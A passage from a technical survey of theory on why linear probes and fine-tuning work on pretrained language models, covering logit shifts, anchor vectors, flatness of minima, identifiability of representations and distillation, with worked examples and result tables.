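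This is the closest that the theorems on full fine-tuning come to language models, but the proof still uses an idealised network that is extremely wide, does regression, has no positional encoding and scales its attention scores in a non-standard way. The paper also assumes that the true rule differs from the pretrained model's output by a combination of kernel functions. This assumption plays the same role as the natural-task assumption, with gradients in place of token probabilities. Both require the label to be linear in something the pretrained network already provides.

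### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

Because the kernel stays fixed, this kind of theory can't describe a network that learns a new feature. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case where the network must learn one. The inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates, and the true output is the sum of m + 1 ReLU units, each of which computes max(0, w · x) for its own weight vector w. Pretraining has found m of these vectors exactly. The network's last unit starts with a tiny weight vector in a random direction.

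A linear probe can't solve this task, since no weighted sum of the old units equals the missing one. If the true vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the best probe on the m old units gives each a weight of 1 + 1/(m + π − 1) instead of the correct weight of 1. When m is 20, this is about 1.045.

That small error undermines the case for probing before fine-tuning. Once fine-tuning begins, the head returns to the correct weights only as the new unit develops, and the old features shift in the meantime. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that training the head first only delays the distortion. This is compatible with the result of Kumar and colleagues, who assumed perfect features and stopped training early in their experiments.

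Their alternative is to give the head a much higher learning rate than the layer below, so that in the limit the head is always the best possible probe for the current features. The new unit's small size also helps, because a unit's direction turns at a rate proportional to one over its squared length. A tiny unit therefore turns much faster than the old ones, which in the limit don't move at all.

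For perpendicular true vectors, the main theorem guarantees that the new unit converges to the missing feature with high probability, provided that m exceeds some constant, d is at least of order m², and the number of labelled examples is at least of order d. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least of order md examples. The new unit can get stuck in false solutions if its random starting direction is too close to the old features, and the condition on d ensures that it isn't.

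In a simulation with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, the network whose head was trained first did well on new data for some epochs and then got worse. Its features ended up about as distorted as those from ordinary fine-tuning. A fast head avoided nearly all the distortion, as did a penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values, but both took many more epochs to reach their best performance. Every method except the plain linear probe brought the training error close to zero, so it was impossible to tell from the training data alone which network had kept its pretrained features.

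## 2022 to 2023: why a low pretraining loss does not guarantee a good probe

The theorems of Saunshi and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues assume exact or nearly exact token probabilities, but a good probe on the hidden state requires more. Cross-entropy depends on the hidden state only through the token probabilities, so a change to the hidden state that barely affects those probabilities barely affects the loss, even if it ruins a probe. In 2023, Wu and colleagues described two such changes and gave conditions on the model and the task that rule them out. In 2022, Liu, Xie and colleagues had trained models with almost equal losses whose probes differed in accuracy by several percentage points (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*).

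### Labels that depend on the true logits

Wu and colleagues assume a true softmax model with hidden states f\* and word vectors g\*:

p\*(y|x) ∝ exp(f\*(x)·g\*(y)).

The function f\* can be as complicated as a large transformer. The trained model, called the student, has the same form with its own f and g, but may have a different number of dimensions. The pretraining gap ε is the average KL divergence between the student's token distribution and the true one.

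In the simplest version, the label is the sign of a weighted sum of true logits,

S\*(x) = Σ_y c(y) f\*(x)·g\*(y),

where only k relevant words, such as "good" and "boring", have non-zero weights. This is a linear probe on f\*(x). There is also a margin: S\*(x) is never closer to zero than some fixed amount, so no text is a borderline case. One might expect that a student with a small enough ε could use the same weights on its own logits and get the same labels. The two counterexamples show that it may not.

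### Rare words cost almost nothing

The KL divergence weights each error in a log-probability by the token's true probability, so a student can get the logit of a rare word badly wrong while the divergence stays small. Suppose the student lowers one word's logit by s and leaves the others unchanged. If the word's true probability q is at most one half, the KL divergence is at most 2sq, but the label score changes by s times the word's weight.

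For example, let the score be the logit of "sublime" minus the logit of "dire". After a favourable review, these words might have probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, which gives a score of log 100, or 4.6. If a student lowers the logit of "sublime" by 6.9, the word's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸, the score falls to −2.3 and the label flips. The bound on the KL divergence is 0.00014 nats, and the exact value, sq + log(1 − q(1 − e^−s)), is about 0.00006. Even a student that made this error in every context would have a far smaller pretraining gap than any practical model.

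The theorem keeps the original weights, whereas a researcher would train new ones. If the student lowered the logit by 6.9 in every context, a new offset would correct the error. But with a slightly different student, no probe works. Suppose "sublime" has a probability of 10⁻⁵ after favourable reviews and 10⁻⁷ after hostile ones. The two kinds of review are equally common and otherwise have the same next-word distribution. A student that always gives "sublime" a probability of 10⁻⁶ has an average KL divergence below 0.00001. It can also give both kinds of review the same hidden state, and then no probe on that state can tell them apart.

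Saunshi and colleagues' definition of a natural task excludes this case unless the weight limit B is very large, because a linear function of the true probabilities would need a weight of about 200,000 on "sublime" to separate the reviews with zero hinge loss. Wu and colleagues use logits, where a modest weight is enough, so they need another way to exclude such tasks.

They argue that a practical label shouldn't depend on whether a word has a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰, so they give each relevant word a threshold b(y):

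S\*(x) = Σ_y a(y) max(0, f\*(x)·g\*(y) − b(y)).

This is a neural network with one hidden layer and one ReLU unit per relevant word. Lowering a logit that is already below its threshold does not change the score. But the label is no longer a linear function of the hidden state, and the thresholds make the label sensitive to another kind of change.

### Shifting every logit

Adding the same constant to every logit in a context does not affect the token probabilities or the difference between any two logits, but it can change whether a single logit exceeds a fixed threshold.

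In the toy example with logits of 0, 2 and 1 for "good", "boring" and "long", a unit that computes max(0, logit of "boring" − 1) outputs 1. Subtracting 2 from every logit leaves the probabilities at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 but changes the unit's output to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the whole label function can also become zero. As long as the true logits are bounded, some student matches the true token distribution exactly, yet the label function applied to its logits is zero for every text.

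Retraining the head can again help if the shift is the same in every context, because lowering all the thresholds by that amount restores the labels. If the shift varies from text to text, a head fitted to one set of reviews may fail on new ones. Minimizing the pretraining loss can't prevent this, because the loss is the same for every possible shift.

### The anchor vector

One solution would be for the partition function to be nearly constant. The probabilities would then determine the logits. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* proves this property for idealised word vectors, but Wu and colleagues found that the partition functions of large GPT-2 and OPT models vary widely between contexts. (OPT is a family of open models from Meta.)

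They propose a weaker property. Set aside a few words, such as the most probable ones, and call the rest the bulk. The bulk partition function is

Z_bulk(x) = Σ_(y in bulk) exp(f(x)·g(y)).

The hypothesis is that there is a fixed vector v₀, the anchor vector, for which

f(x)·v₀ ≈ log Z_bulk(x)

in every context. Subtracting this quantity from a word's logit gives

f(x)·(g(y) − v₀) ≈ log [p(y|x) / p(bulk|x)],

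the log of the word's probability relative to that of the whole bulk. A shift adds the same number to the logit and to log Z_bulk, so it cancels out. In the toy example, if "long" is the bulk, log Z_bulk is 1 before the shift and −1 after it. The difference for "boring" is 1 in both cases.

Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on four sizes of GPT-2 and three of OPT, with hidden states of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. They ran the models on about 70,000 tokens of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fitted v₀ by least squares. The bulk was every token except the most probable ones in that context. These are the mean squared errors in log Z_bulk, by the number of tokens they removed:

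| Model | None | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 626 | 651 | 686 | 727 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.032 | 0.0022 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.028 | 0.0019 |
| OPT-125M | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| OPT-350M | 2.24 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |

Since log Z_bulk is typically around 10 and varies by a similar amount, the fit is good for four of the seven models. Wu and colleagues name GPT-2 Medium and OPT-350M as weaker cases. They don't discuss the smallest GPT-2, the size on which Saunshi and colleagues tested their theory. Its typical error is about 25 and grows as more tokens are removed.

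Nobody has explained why anchor vectors exist. The unembedding vectors may share a large common component, which would make the logits rise and fall together. The vectors in these models do mostly point in similar directions, but Wu and colleagues leave the question open. There seems to be no published test of the anchor vector on newer models.

### A bound for a nonlinear head

With an anchor vector in both the true model and the student, the label becomes the sign of

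S\*(x) = Σ_y a(y) max(0, f\*(x)·(g\*(y) − v₀\*) − b(y)),

and the head on the student has the same form. Theorem 3 guarantees that some head of this kind has an error rate of at most

288ε / (μ p² Γ²).

The symbols are:

- ε is the pretraining gap.
- μ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task, like γ in Saunshi and colleagues' bound.
- p is the smallest probability that the bulk has in any context under the true distribution. The bulk can't include any relevant words.
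- Γ is the normalised margin, the smallest absolute value of S\*(x) divided by k times the largest absolute weight a(y). Dividing in this way stops anyone from improving the bound by rescaling the weights or duplicating words.

The theorem also requires Γ to be less than 6 and more than eight times the largest error in the anchor approximation.

The proof gives the student's head the true label's weights and thresholds. If this head misclassifies a text, its score must differ from the true score by at least the margin. That requires an error in the token probabilities, either in the total for the bulk or in the probabilities of relevant words relative to the bulk. In both cases, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least pΓ/24, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least p²Γ²/288. Every misclassified text therefore adds at least a fixed amount to the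 loss, and when ε is small, the head can misclassify only a few texts. The factor μ accounts for the change from pretraining text to task text.

Because of the margin, the bound is proportional to ε, whereas the bound in Saunshi and colleagues' theorem is proportional to √ε. But ε must still be very small. With μ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and Γ = 1, ε is multiplied by 2,304, so guaranteeing an error of at most 5% requires an ε of about 2 in 100,000.

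Those values are already favourable. The theorem requires thresholds of at least about −log(4k), so a relevant word has an effect only if its probability is more than 1/(4k) times the bulk's. With five relevant words and a bulk probability of 0.5, a word with a probability below 0.025 has no effect. Few sentiment words reach 0.025 after a review unless a prompt such as "This movie is" makes them more likely.

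These thresholds also limit the margin. When the bulk has a probability of 0.5, the relevant words share at most 0.5. Some must have positive weights and others negative ones, and an even split gives the largest margin. If k/2 words share the probability equally, each is at most eight times its minimum threshold, which contributes log 8, or 2.08, to the score. Averaged over all k words, this gives a Γ of at most 1.04. The example above is therefore close to the best case the theorem allows at p = 0.5.

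The GPT-2 and OPT experiment also suggests that two of the conditions conflict. With Γ = 1, the error in the anchor approximation must stay below 0.125 in every context. For GPT-2 XL, the typical error is 0.35 with ten tokens removed and 0.04 with 10,000 removed. But after removing the 10,000 most probable tokens, the bulk has very little probability, and p enters the bound as 1/p². If p is 0.01, ε must be about 9 in a billion for the same 5% guarantee.

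The theorem concerns a nonlinear head, so it gives a guarantee for a linear probe only if every relevant word stays above its threshold in every text. In that case, the maximum with zero has no effect, and the head is a linear probe with an offset. This condition is unlikely to hold for sentiment, because "good" would have to stay fairly probable after a hostile review. Like Wei and colleagues' theorems, the theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist.

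### Equal losses, different probes

The counterexamples are artificial, so they don't show whether training ever produces such models. Liu and colleagues studied this with text from known sources, where they could calculate the true token probabilities and the lowest possible loss. One source was a random probabilistic grammar with 50 symbols and a vocabulary of 200 tokens. The grammar generates a sentence by repeatedly splitting symbols into smaller ones, which produces a tree. The downstream tasks were to identify the symbol that covers a stretch of 32 tokens (task A), 16 (task B) or 8 (task C).

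They compared three masked language models by training linear probes on the hidden states of all tokens together:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two are transformers with 235 million parameters. The adversarial one was trained to predict tokens well while making its hidden states as useless as possible for the downstream task. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose hidden states are the true token probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss and the least accurate probes.

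The adversarial result proves that one architecture can reach nearly the same loss with much worse hidden states. It doesn't show that this would happen by accident, because the training used downstream labels to find such a model. The losses also aren't exactly optimal. The ordinary model's loss is still 0.008 above the minimum, over a hundred times the gap that was enough to flip the label in the "sublime" example. Differences in the probabilities of rare tokens could therefore explain some of the difference in accuracy.

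The lookup table has no such gap. A probe on its exact probabilities did 18.7 points worse on task A than one on a trained network, which directly challenges the idea that a probe works because the labels are linear in the token probabilities. In a grammar, the probabilities of a missing word depend directly only on nearby symbols in the tree, so a linear function of them need not reveal the symbol at the top. The trained network must have computed something about the larger structure and kept it in its hidden states. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the inputs, as it may in Saunshi and colleagues' comparison of probabilities with hidden states.

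Two ordinary changes to training had similar effects. Probe accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Probes were also more accurate on larger models than on smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 points on text from the grammar, 4.5 on text from a hidden Markov model and 2.0 on text sampled from a small OPT model. Wei and colleagues' theorem covers text from a hidden Markov model, but only for a head on the output probabilities.

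None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, because two models with the same guarantee can exceed it by different amounts.

### The flatness explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm is more likely to reach some of the lowest-loss models than others, and that the models it tends to reach have better hidden states. They characterise these models by their flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

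For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 has zero loss, and the trace of the Hessian at such a pair is u² + v². The trace is 2 when both weights are 1 but just over 100 when they are 10 and 0.1.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) drifts towards flatter minima because language is random. Even when the model's probabilities are exact, the next token varies, so the individual updates don't vanish. At a minimum, the covariance of these updates equals the Hessian, which means that the weights jitter more where the loss is sharper. Liu and colleagues adapt an earlier result about SGD to prove that, for a very small learning rate η, the weights follow

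dθ/dt = −¼ ∇ Tr(∇²L(θ))

along the set of minima, where L is the pretraining loss. The gradient on the right includes only directions within that set. One unit of t takes 1/η² steps, so halving the learning rate makes the same drift take four times as long. This would explain why probes improve after the loss has stopped falling. The theorem assumes plain SGD that starts at an exact minimum, and that the minima form a smooth connected surface. Most of the experiments used AdamW, a different optimiser.

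In the measurements, a lower trace went with higher accuracy, which fits the theory. On task C, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial one. Across model sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To make these traces comparable, Liu and colleagues treated each smaller model as a larger one with duplicated weights.

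These are correlations, however, and flatness can't be the whole cause. In the model with two weights, suppose u multiplies the input to give a feature and v is the output weight. The two solutions' features then differ only in scale, so an unpenalised probe works equally well on either, although one trace is 50 times the other. Flatness can only help if the flatter model's features also differ by more than scale.

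Liu and colleagues prove, in one small case, that the flattest network with zero pretraining loss gives a good linear probe. The text consists of opening and closing brackets in equal numbers, and a one-layer transformer must fill in a missing one. The network can either count the brackets with two neurons or combine many random features. Its loss is zero either way, but the counting solution is flatter because its active neurons never cancel each other out. The downstream task is to find the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets in arbitrary strings. A linear head trained on the flattest network's frozen features, using the smallest weights that fit n labelled strings, makes no errors with probability at least 1 − 2^−n. The proof covers only this toy language and squared loss.

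### Later tests

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether flatness predicts task performance in models they fine-tuned for four commercial tasks. They compared 224 runs of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with different learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, dataset and fine-tuning method, a lower validation loss went with better task performance. Flatness was a weaker predictor, and in one group of runs the sharper models did better. When two runs had losses within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter one did better 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the group.

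Flatness was more useful for predicting how well the models still followed general instructions. Across eight checkpoints from two optimisers, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with a general instruction-following score, compared with −0.36 for the loss. This test is closer to what Liu and colleagues proposed, because their downstream tasks also differed from the training task. But eight checkpoints is a small sample, and the experiments involved neither pretraining nor probes.

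A different explanation comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*. Let θ be the pretrained weights and θ_T the nearest weights that minimise the loss L_T on a downstream task. Then

L_T(θ) = L_T(θ_T) + ½ ‖θ − θ_T‖² × (curvature of L_T between the two points).

The last term is smaller when the task loss is flatter or when θ is closer to θ_T. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure so that different data sources pull the weights in more similar directions, which should bring the minima for different tasks closer together. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary model, although the two had nearly the same pretraining loss (1.602 and 1.606). The largest gain was on school-level maths problems, from 44% to 59%.

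This extends the finding about equal losses to a much larger model and more realistic text, but it uses benchmarks instead of probes. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because the distance to the minimum for those maths problems fell by less than 3%. Changing the optimiser also doesn't always matter. When Chen and colleagues compared AdamW with another optimiser, Muon, models with the same pretraining loss had almost the same downstream loss.

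*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct later evidence about probes. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step and is commonly set to 0.1. They then trained linear probes at each layer to classify sentiment in the Stanford film reviews and topics in AG News, two tasks that Saunshi and colleagues had also used.

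Stronger weight decay generally gave more accurate probes at every layer, in all five combinations of model family, size and training length. In one of them, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 trained on 140 tokens per parameter, stronger decay also raised the pretraining loss, from 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. So choosing the model with the lowest loss could mean choosing one with worse probes, even among models that differ only in weight decay and were trained on ordinary text.

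The relationship between weight decay and probe accuracy wasn't perfectly consistent, and very strong decay can badly damage pretraining. Weight decay also lowered the rank of the attention matrices and reduced overfitting, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the labels easier to read. Han and colleagues did not measure flatness or look for an anchor vector, and either could have changed along with probe accuracy.

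## 2021 to 2025: when models with the same predictions share their linear probes

Liu and colleagues' transformers had nearly equal losses, yet probes trained on them differed in accuracy. But if two models assign exactly the same token probabilities and have hidden states with the same number of dimensions, then under a mild condition one model's hidden states are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Any linear probe that works on one model therefore has a counterpart that works on the other.

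These results are about identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters produces a given distribution. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Roeder and colleagues therefore asked how far the token probabilities determine the function f that maps a context to a hidden state, regardless of which weights compute it. Two models are distribution-equivalent if they assign the same token probabilities in every context.

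### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let f and g be one model's hidden states and unembedding vectors. Let f′ and g′ be those of a distribution-equivalent model with the same number of dimensions, d. Choose a reference token y₀. The log of the ratio of two token probabilities is a difference between logits, so for every context x and token y,

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

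Now choose d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a d × d matrix L. Let L′ hold the other model's differences for the same tokens. The d equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), so f(x) = M f′(x), where M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

The same M works for every context. Roeder and colleagues assume that L and L′ are both invertible, which makes M invertible too. Later papers assume the diversity condition for only one model, whose hidden states and unembedding differences must each span the whole d-dimensional space. This makes M invertible because the vectors M f′(x) can span the space only if M has full rank.

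The condition requires at least d + 1 tokens, which is 769 for the smallest GPT-2, a small fraction of its vocabulary. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly drawn unembedding vectors violate the condition with probability zero. Trained vectors could still come close to violating it if they hardly differ in some direction.

For a probe with weights w and offset b,

w·f(x) + b = (Mᵀw)·f′(x) + b.

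A probe with weights Mᵀw on the second model therefore gives each text the same score as the probe w on the first. One of the two "models" can also be the source of the text. If the text follows a softmax formula with d-dimensional hidden states f\*, and the label is linear in f\*(x), then the label is linear in the hidden states of every d-dimensional model that has learned the token probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues' logit shifts don't contradict this, because adding the same arbitrary amount to every logit requires a direction in which all the unembedding vectors have the same component, and the diversity condition excludes that.

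The two probes may still need different numbers of labels, because M can stretch some directions and shrink others, which can make Mᵀw much longer than w.

### Two models and three words

The following two models have two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three words:

| Vector | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding of "long" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of "good" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
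| Unembedding of "boring" | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Hidden state, favourable review | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Hidden state, hostile review | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |

After the favourable review, the logits of "good", "boring" and "long" are 2, 0 and 0 in both models, so "good" has a probability of 0.79. After the hostile review, they are −1, 1 and 0, so "boring" has a probability of 0.67. Multiplying each hidden state of Model 2 by the matrix M, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives the corresponding hidden state of Model 1.

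A probe on Model 1 with weights (1, −1) gives the reviews scores of 2 and −2. A probe on Model 2 with weights (0, 2) gives the same scores. Model 1 spreads the sentiment over two coordinates, while Model 2 keeps it in one. The token probabilities are the same either way, so this theory can't explain why Radford and colleagues found sentiment concentrated in a single unit.

### How alike trained models are

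Trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close to linear the relation between their representations was. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear transformations of two sets of vectors that make their coordinates as correlated as possible. A mean correlation of 1 indicates that each set is a linear transformation of the other, and a mean of 0 indicates that they have no linear relation.

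In a simulation with 18 classes, a network of the same architecture generated the labels, so an exact fit was possible. The mean correlation between two independently initialised networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In networks that matched patches of CIFAR-10 images, similarity increased with more training, more data and wider layers.

For language, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final hidden states were much more alike across the models than those from three earlier layers, as one would expect from a theorem about the final layer. But the evidence is indirect, because the four models have hidden states of different sizes, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the comparison used only the leading principal components of each.

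The theorem also doesn't cover the middle layers, where probes often work best. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the approach to any layer, provided that the network above it is locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches and shrinks small distances only by limited factors. Two models' representations at that layer then nearly match after a rigid transformation, such as a rotation. Linear probes should therefore transfer approximately, and more closely the less the upper layers of a real language model distort distances.

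### Directions that don't affect predictions

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. In one of their examples, which lacks diversity, "long", "good" and "boring" have unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from "long" are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the token probabilities depend only on the second coordinate of the hidden state, while the first adds the same amount to every logit.

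Another model can therefore change the first coordinate in any way without affecting the token probabilities. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to it, which bends a straight line of hidden states into a curve. A probe on the second coordinate still works in both models, but a probe on the first may work in only one.

In general, let F be the space that the hidden states span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Any part of a hidden state that is perpendicular to G has no effect on the predictions. Likewise, any part of an unembedding difference that is perpendicular to F has none. Projecting G onto F gives the subspace E of hidden-state directions that matter, and projecting F onto G gives the corresponding subspace U for the unembeddings. E and U have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity:

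dim E = dim F − dim(F ∩ G⊥),

where G⊥ contains every vector perpendicular to G. If the hidden states span three dimensions but the unembedding differences all lie in a plane, the effective complexity is 2, and a model with two-dimensional hidden states can make identical predictions.

Their Theorem 5 covers models of any two sizes. Two models are distribution-equivalent exactly when they have the same effective complexity and are related by two invertible linear maps that together leave every difference between logits unchanged. One map takes the part of the first model's hidden states that lies in E to the part of the second model's hidden states that lies in E's counterpart. The other does the same for the unembedding differences within U and its counterpart. When the diversity condition holds, E and U are the whole space, and for models of equal size the theorem reduces to the earlier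 result.

A probe whose weights lie in E uses only what the models share, so every distribution-equivalent model has a matching probe. This is not guaranteed for probes with weights outside E. For example, the third dimension of the larger model above might encode whether the reviewer saw the film on a weekday, and a probe could then read this from the hidden state. The two-dimensional model has no counterpart to that dimension, so a probe on it may be unable to recover this information.

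### Probing for the answer to a question

To say which probes the models share, Marconato and colleagues define the label by the model's own answer to a question. Take a text s, append the query q = "Is the text written in English?", and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The model has the property of relational linear probing for this query if some weights w and offset b satisfy

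log [p("yes" | s, q) / p("no" | s, q)] = w·f(s) + b

for every text s. The right side uses the hidden state from before the question appears. For queries with more than two answers, a softmax over several linear scores must match the model's probabilities, rescaled so that the chosen answers sum to one.

Unlike the four definitions of the ground truth, this target is correct only if the model is. If the model misclassifies Dutch as English, a perfect probe does too. The definition also requires the equation to hold exactly for every possible string, including nonsense. This is stricter than ordinary practice, where a probe only has to classify most texts in a sample correctly.

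Proposition 13 gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that appending the query changes the hidden state by a linear map plus a constant, at least in the directions that matter for the answer:

P f(s, q) = P (A f(s) + a),

where P projects onto a subspace Γ that contains δ = g("yes") − g("no"). The matrix A and the vector a depend on the query but not on the text. Marconato and colleagues call this property relational linearity. The log-odds of "yes" are then

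δ·f(s, q) = δ·(A f(s) + a) = (Aᵀδ)·f(s) + a·δ,

so the probe's weights are Aᵀδ and its offset is a·δ.

For example, suppose a query gives weights of (0, 3) and an offset of −1. A text with hidden state (5, 1) then has log-odds of 2, so the model's probability of "yes" rather than "no" is 0.88. The first coordinate doesn't affect this result because its weight is 0.

Relational linearity is a substantial assumption, because a transformer could respond to an appended question in a very nonlinear way. Marconato and colleagues cite experiments that found it in hidden layers of language models, but they don't prove that it should arise.

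### All models or none

Theorem 14 concerns two distribution-equivalent models, the first of which has relational linearity for a query on a subspace Γ. It has two conditions:

- Γ lies within U, so the relevant answer directions affect the predictions.
- Every vector Aᵀγ, for γ in Γ, lies within E. These vectors include the probe's weights.

The second model then has relational linearity for the same query, on a corresponding subspace. By Proposition 13, the same is true of linear probing. Both conditions hold if the model satisfies the diversity condition.

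Distribution-equivalent models have the same log-odds of "yes" to "no", because these depend only on token probabilities. Their hidden states within E are also the same, up to an invertible linear map. So if a linear probe can recover the log-odds exactly from that part of the hidden state in one model, a linear probe can do the same in all the others.

This theorem can explain why probes that work on one model also work on others, but not why they work on the first. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" were the product of two coordinates of f(s), each of which can be positive or negative. No linear probe on f(s) could reproduce them, and under the diversity condition, neither could a linear probe on any distribution-equivalent model of the same size. The theorem therefore allows a linear probe to work on all of these models or on none of them. Marconato and colleagues leave the origin of linearity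 open, while other theories try to derive it from latent concepts that generate the text.

They also note a regularity that their theorem doesn't predict. In many models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest", and plots of the vectors' leading principal components show such patterns. Equal predictions guarantee parallels only within U, and outside U the vectors could be so distorted that the distortions dominated the plots.

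Since the plots look regular, the distortions in real models are probably small. This may be because developers happen to choose sizes for which the diversity condition holds, or because the architecture or training algorithm makes some distribution-equivalent models more likely than others. The second explanation is close to what Liu and colleagues proposed with flatness.

### Why exact agreement is out of reach

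If two models can both express the true token distribution and both reach the lowest possible loss, they are distribution-equivalent. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why real models may be unable to express that distribution. First, the number of dimensions is fixed in advance and may be too small, and perhaps no finite number is enough. Second, a softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text. Matching a probability of zero would require an infinite difference between logits.

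Their theorem also requires a shared vocabulary, because models that split text into different tokens have no common next-token distribution to compare. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a version of the theorem might hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they don't prove it.

For trained models, it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply that their hidden states are nearly linearly related. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) starts from a negative result of 2025, which showed that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map brings their hidden states close together.

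A toy case with seven equally common tokens, numbered 0 to 6, illustrates this. Suppose each context almost determines the next token. The first model places the unembedding vectors in numerical order at seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Each context's hidden state has length 30 and points towards the correct token's vector. The second model is the same except that it doubles every token's angle, which changes the order around the circle to 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3.

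Both models give the right token a probability above 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0006 nats. Yet the canonical correlations between their hidden states are exactly zero. Suppose a label is positive when the next token is 0, 1 or 2. A straight line can separate the contexts of these tokens from the rest in the first model, where the tokens are neighbours, but not in the second, where other tokens lie between them.

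A linear classifier on the token probabilities still works in both models because it only has to add up the probabilities of tokens 0, 1 and 2. This is consistent with Saunshi and colleagues' first theorem.

### A distance between logits

Nielsen and colleagues propose another measure of how close two models are. They shift each model's logits to average zero in every context, then take the root mean square of the Euclidean distance between the two logit vectors. In the seven-token example, this logit distance is 79, more than the length of either logit vector (56), because the wrong tokens are improbable under both models but have very different log-probabilities.

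If the logit distance between two models is small, a linear probe on the first can be converted into a linear probe on the second with similar scores. Suppose the probe's weights are a combination of the first model's unembedding vectors, w = Σ_y a(y) g(y), so that its score is Σ_y a(y) × logit(y) plus an offset. Using the same coefficients on the second model's logits changes the score by at most the length of a times the distance between the logit vectors. The new score is still a linear function of the second model's hidden state.

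Theorem 4.3 turns this into a bound. If a label's probabilities are exactly a softmax of linear scores in the first model, some probe on the second model reproduces them with a KL divergence of at most

½ ‖A‖² × (logit distance)².

Here A is the matrix of coefficients for all the label's classes, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If ‖A‖ is 1 and the logit distance is 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.005 nats. The guarantee is weaker for labels that depend on directions in which the unembedding vectors barely differ, because the coefficients must then be large.

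KL divergence can limit the logit distance only if no token is too improbable. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, where τ is below one third, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even in this best case, the bound guarantees a logit distance of at most 1 only if the divergence is no more than about 4 hundred-millionths of a nat. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on 1/τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

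### What students keep from their teachers

Nielsen and colleagues tested the theory with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. One dataset consisted of synthetic bird images from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The researchers trained the teachers on both the classes and the attributes. They then trained students to match the teacher's output distribution by minimising either the KL divergence or the errors in the logits:

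| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit errors | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit errors | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute at random would give about 3%. The student trained on KL divergence classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear probe could read.

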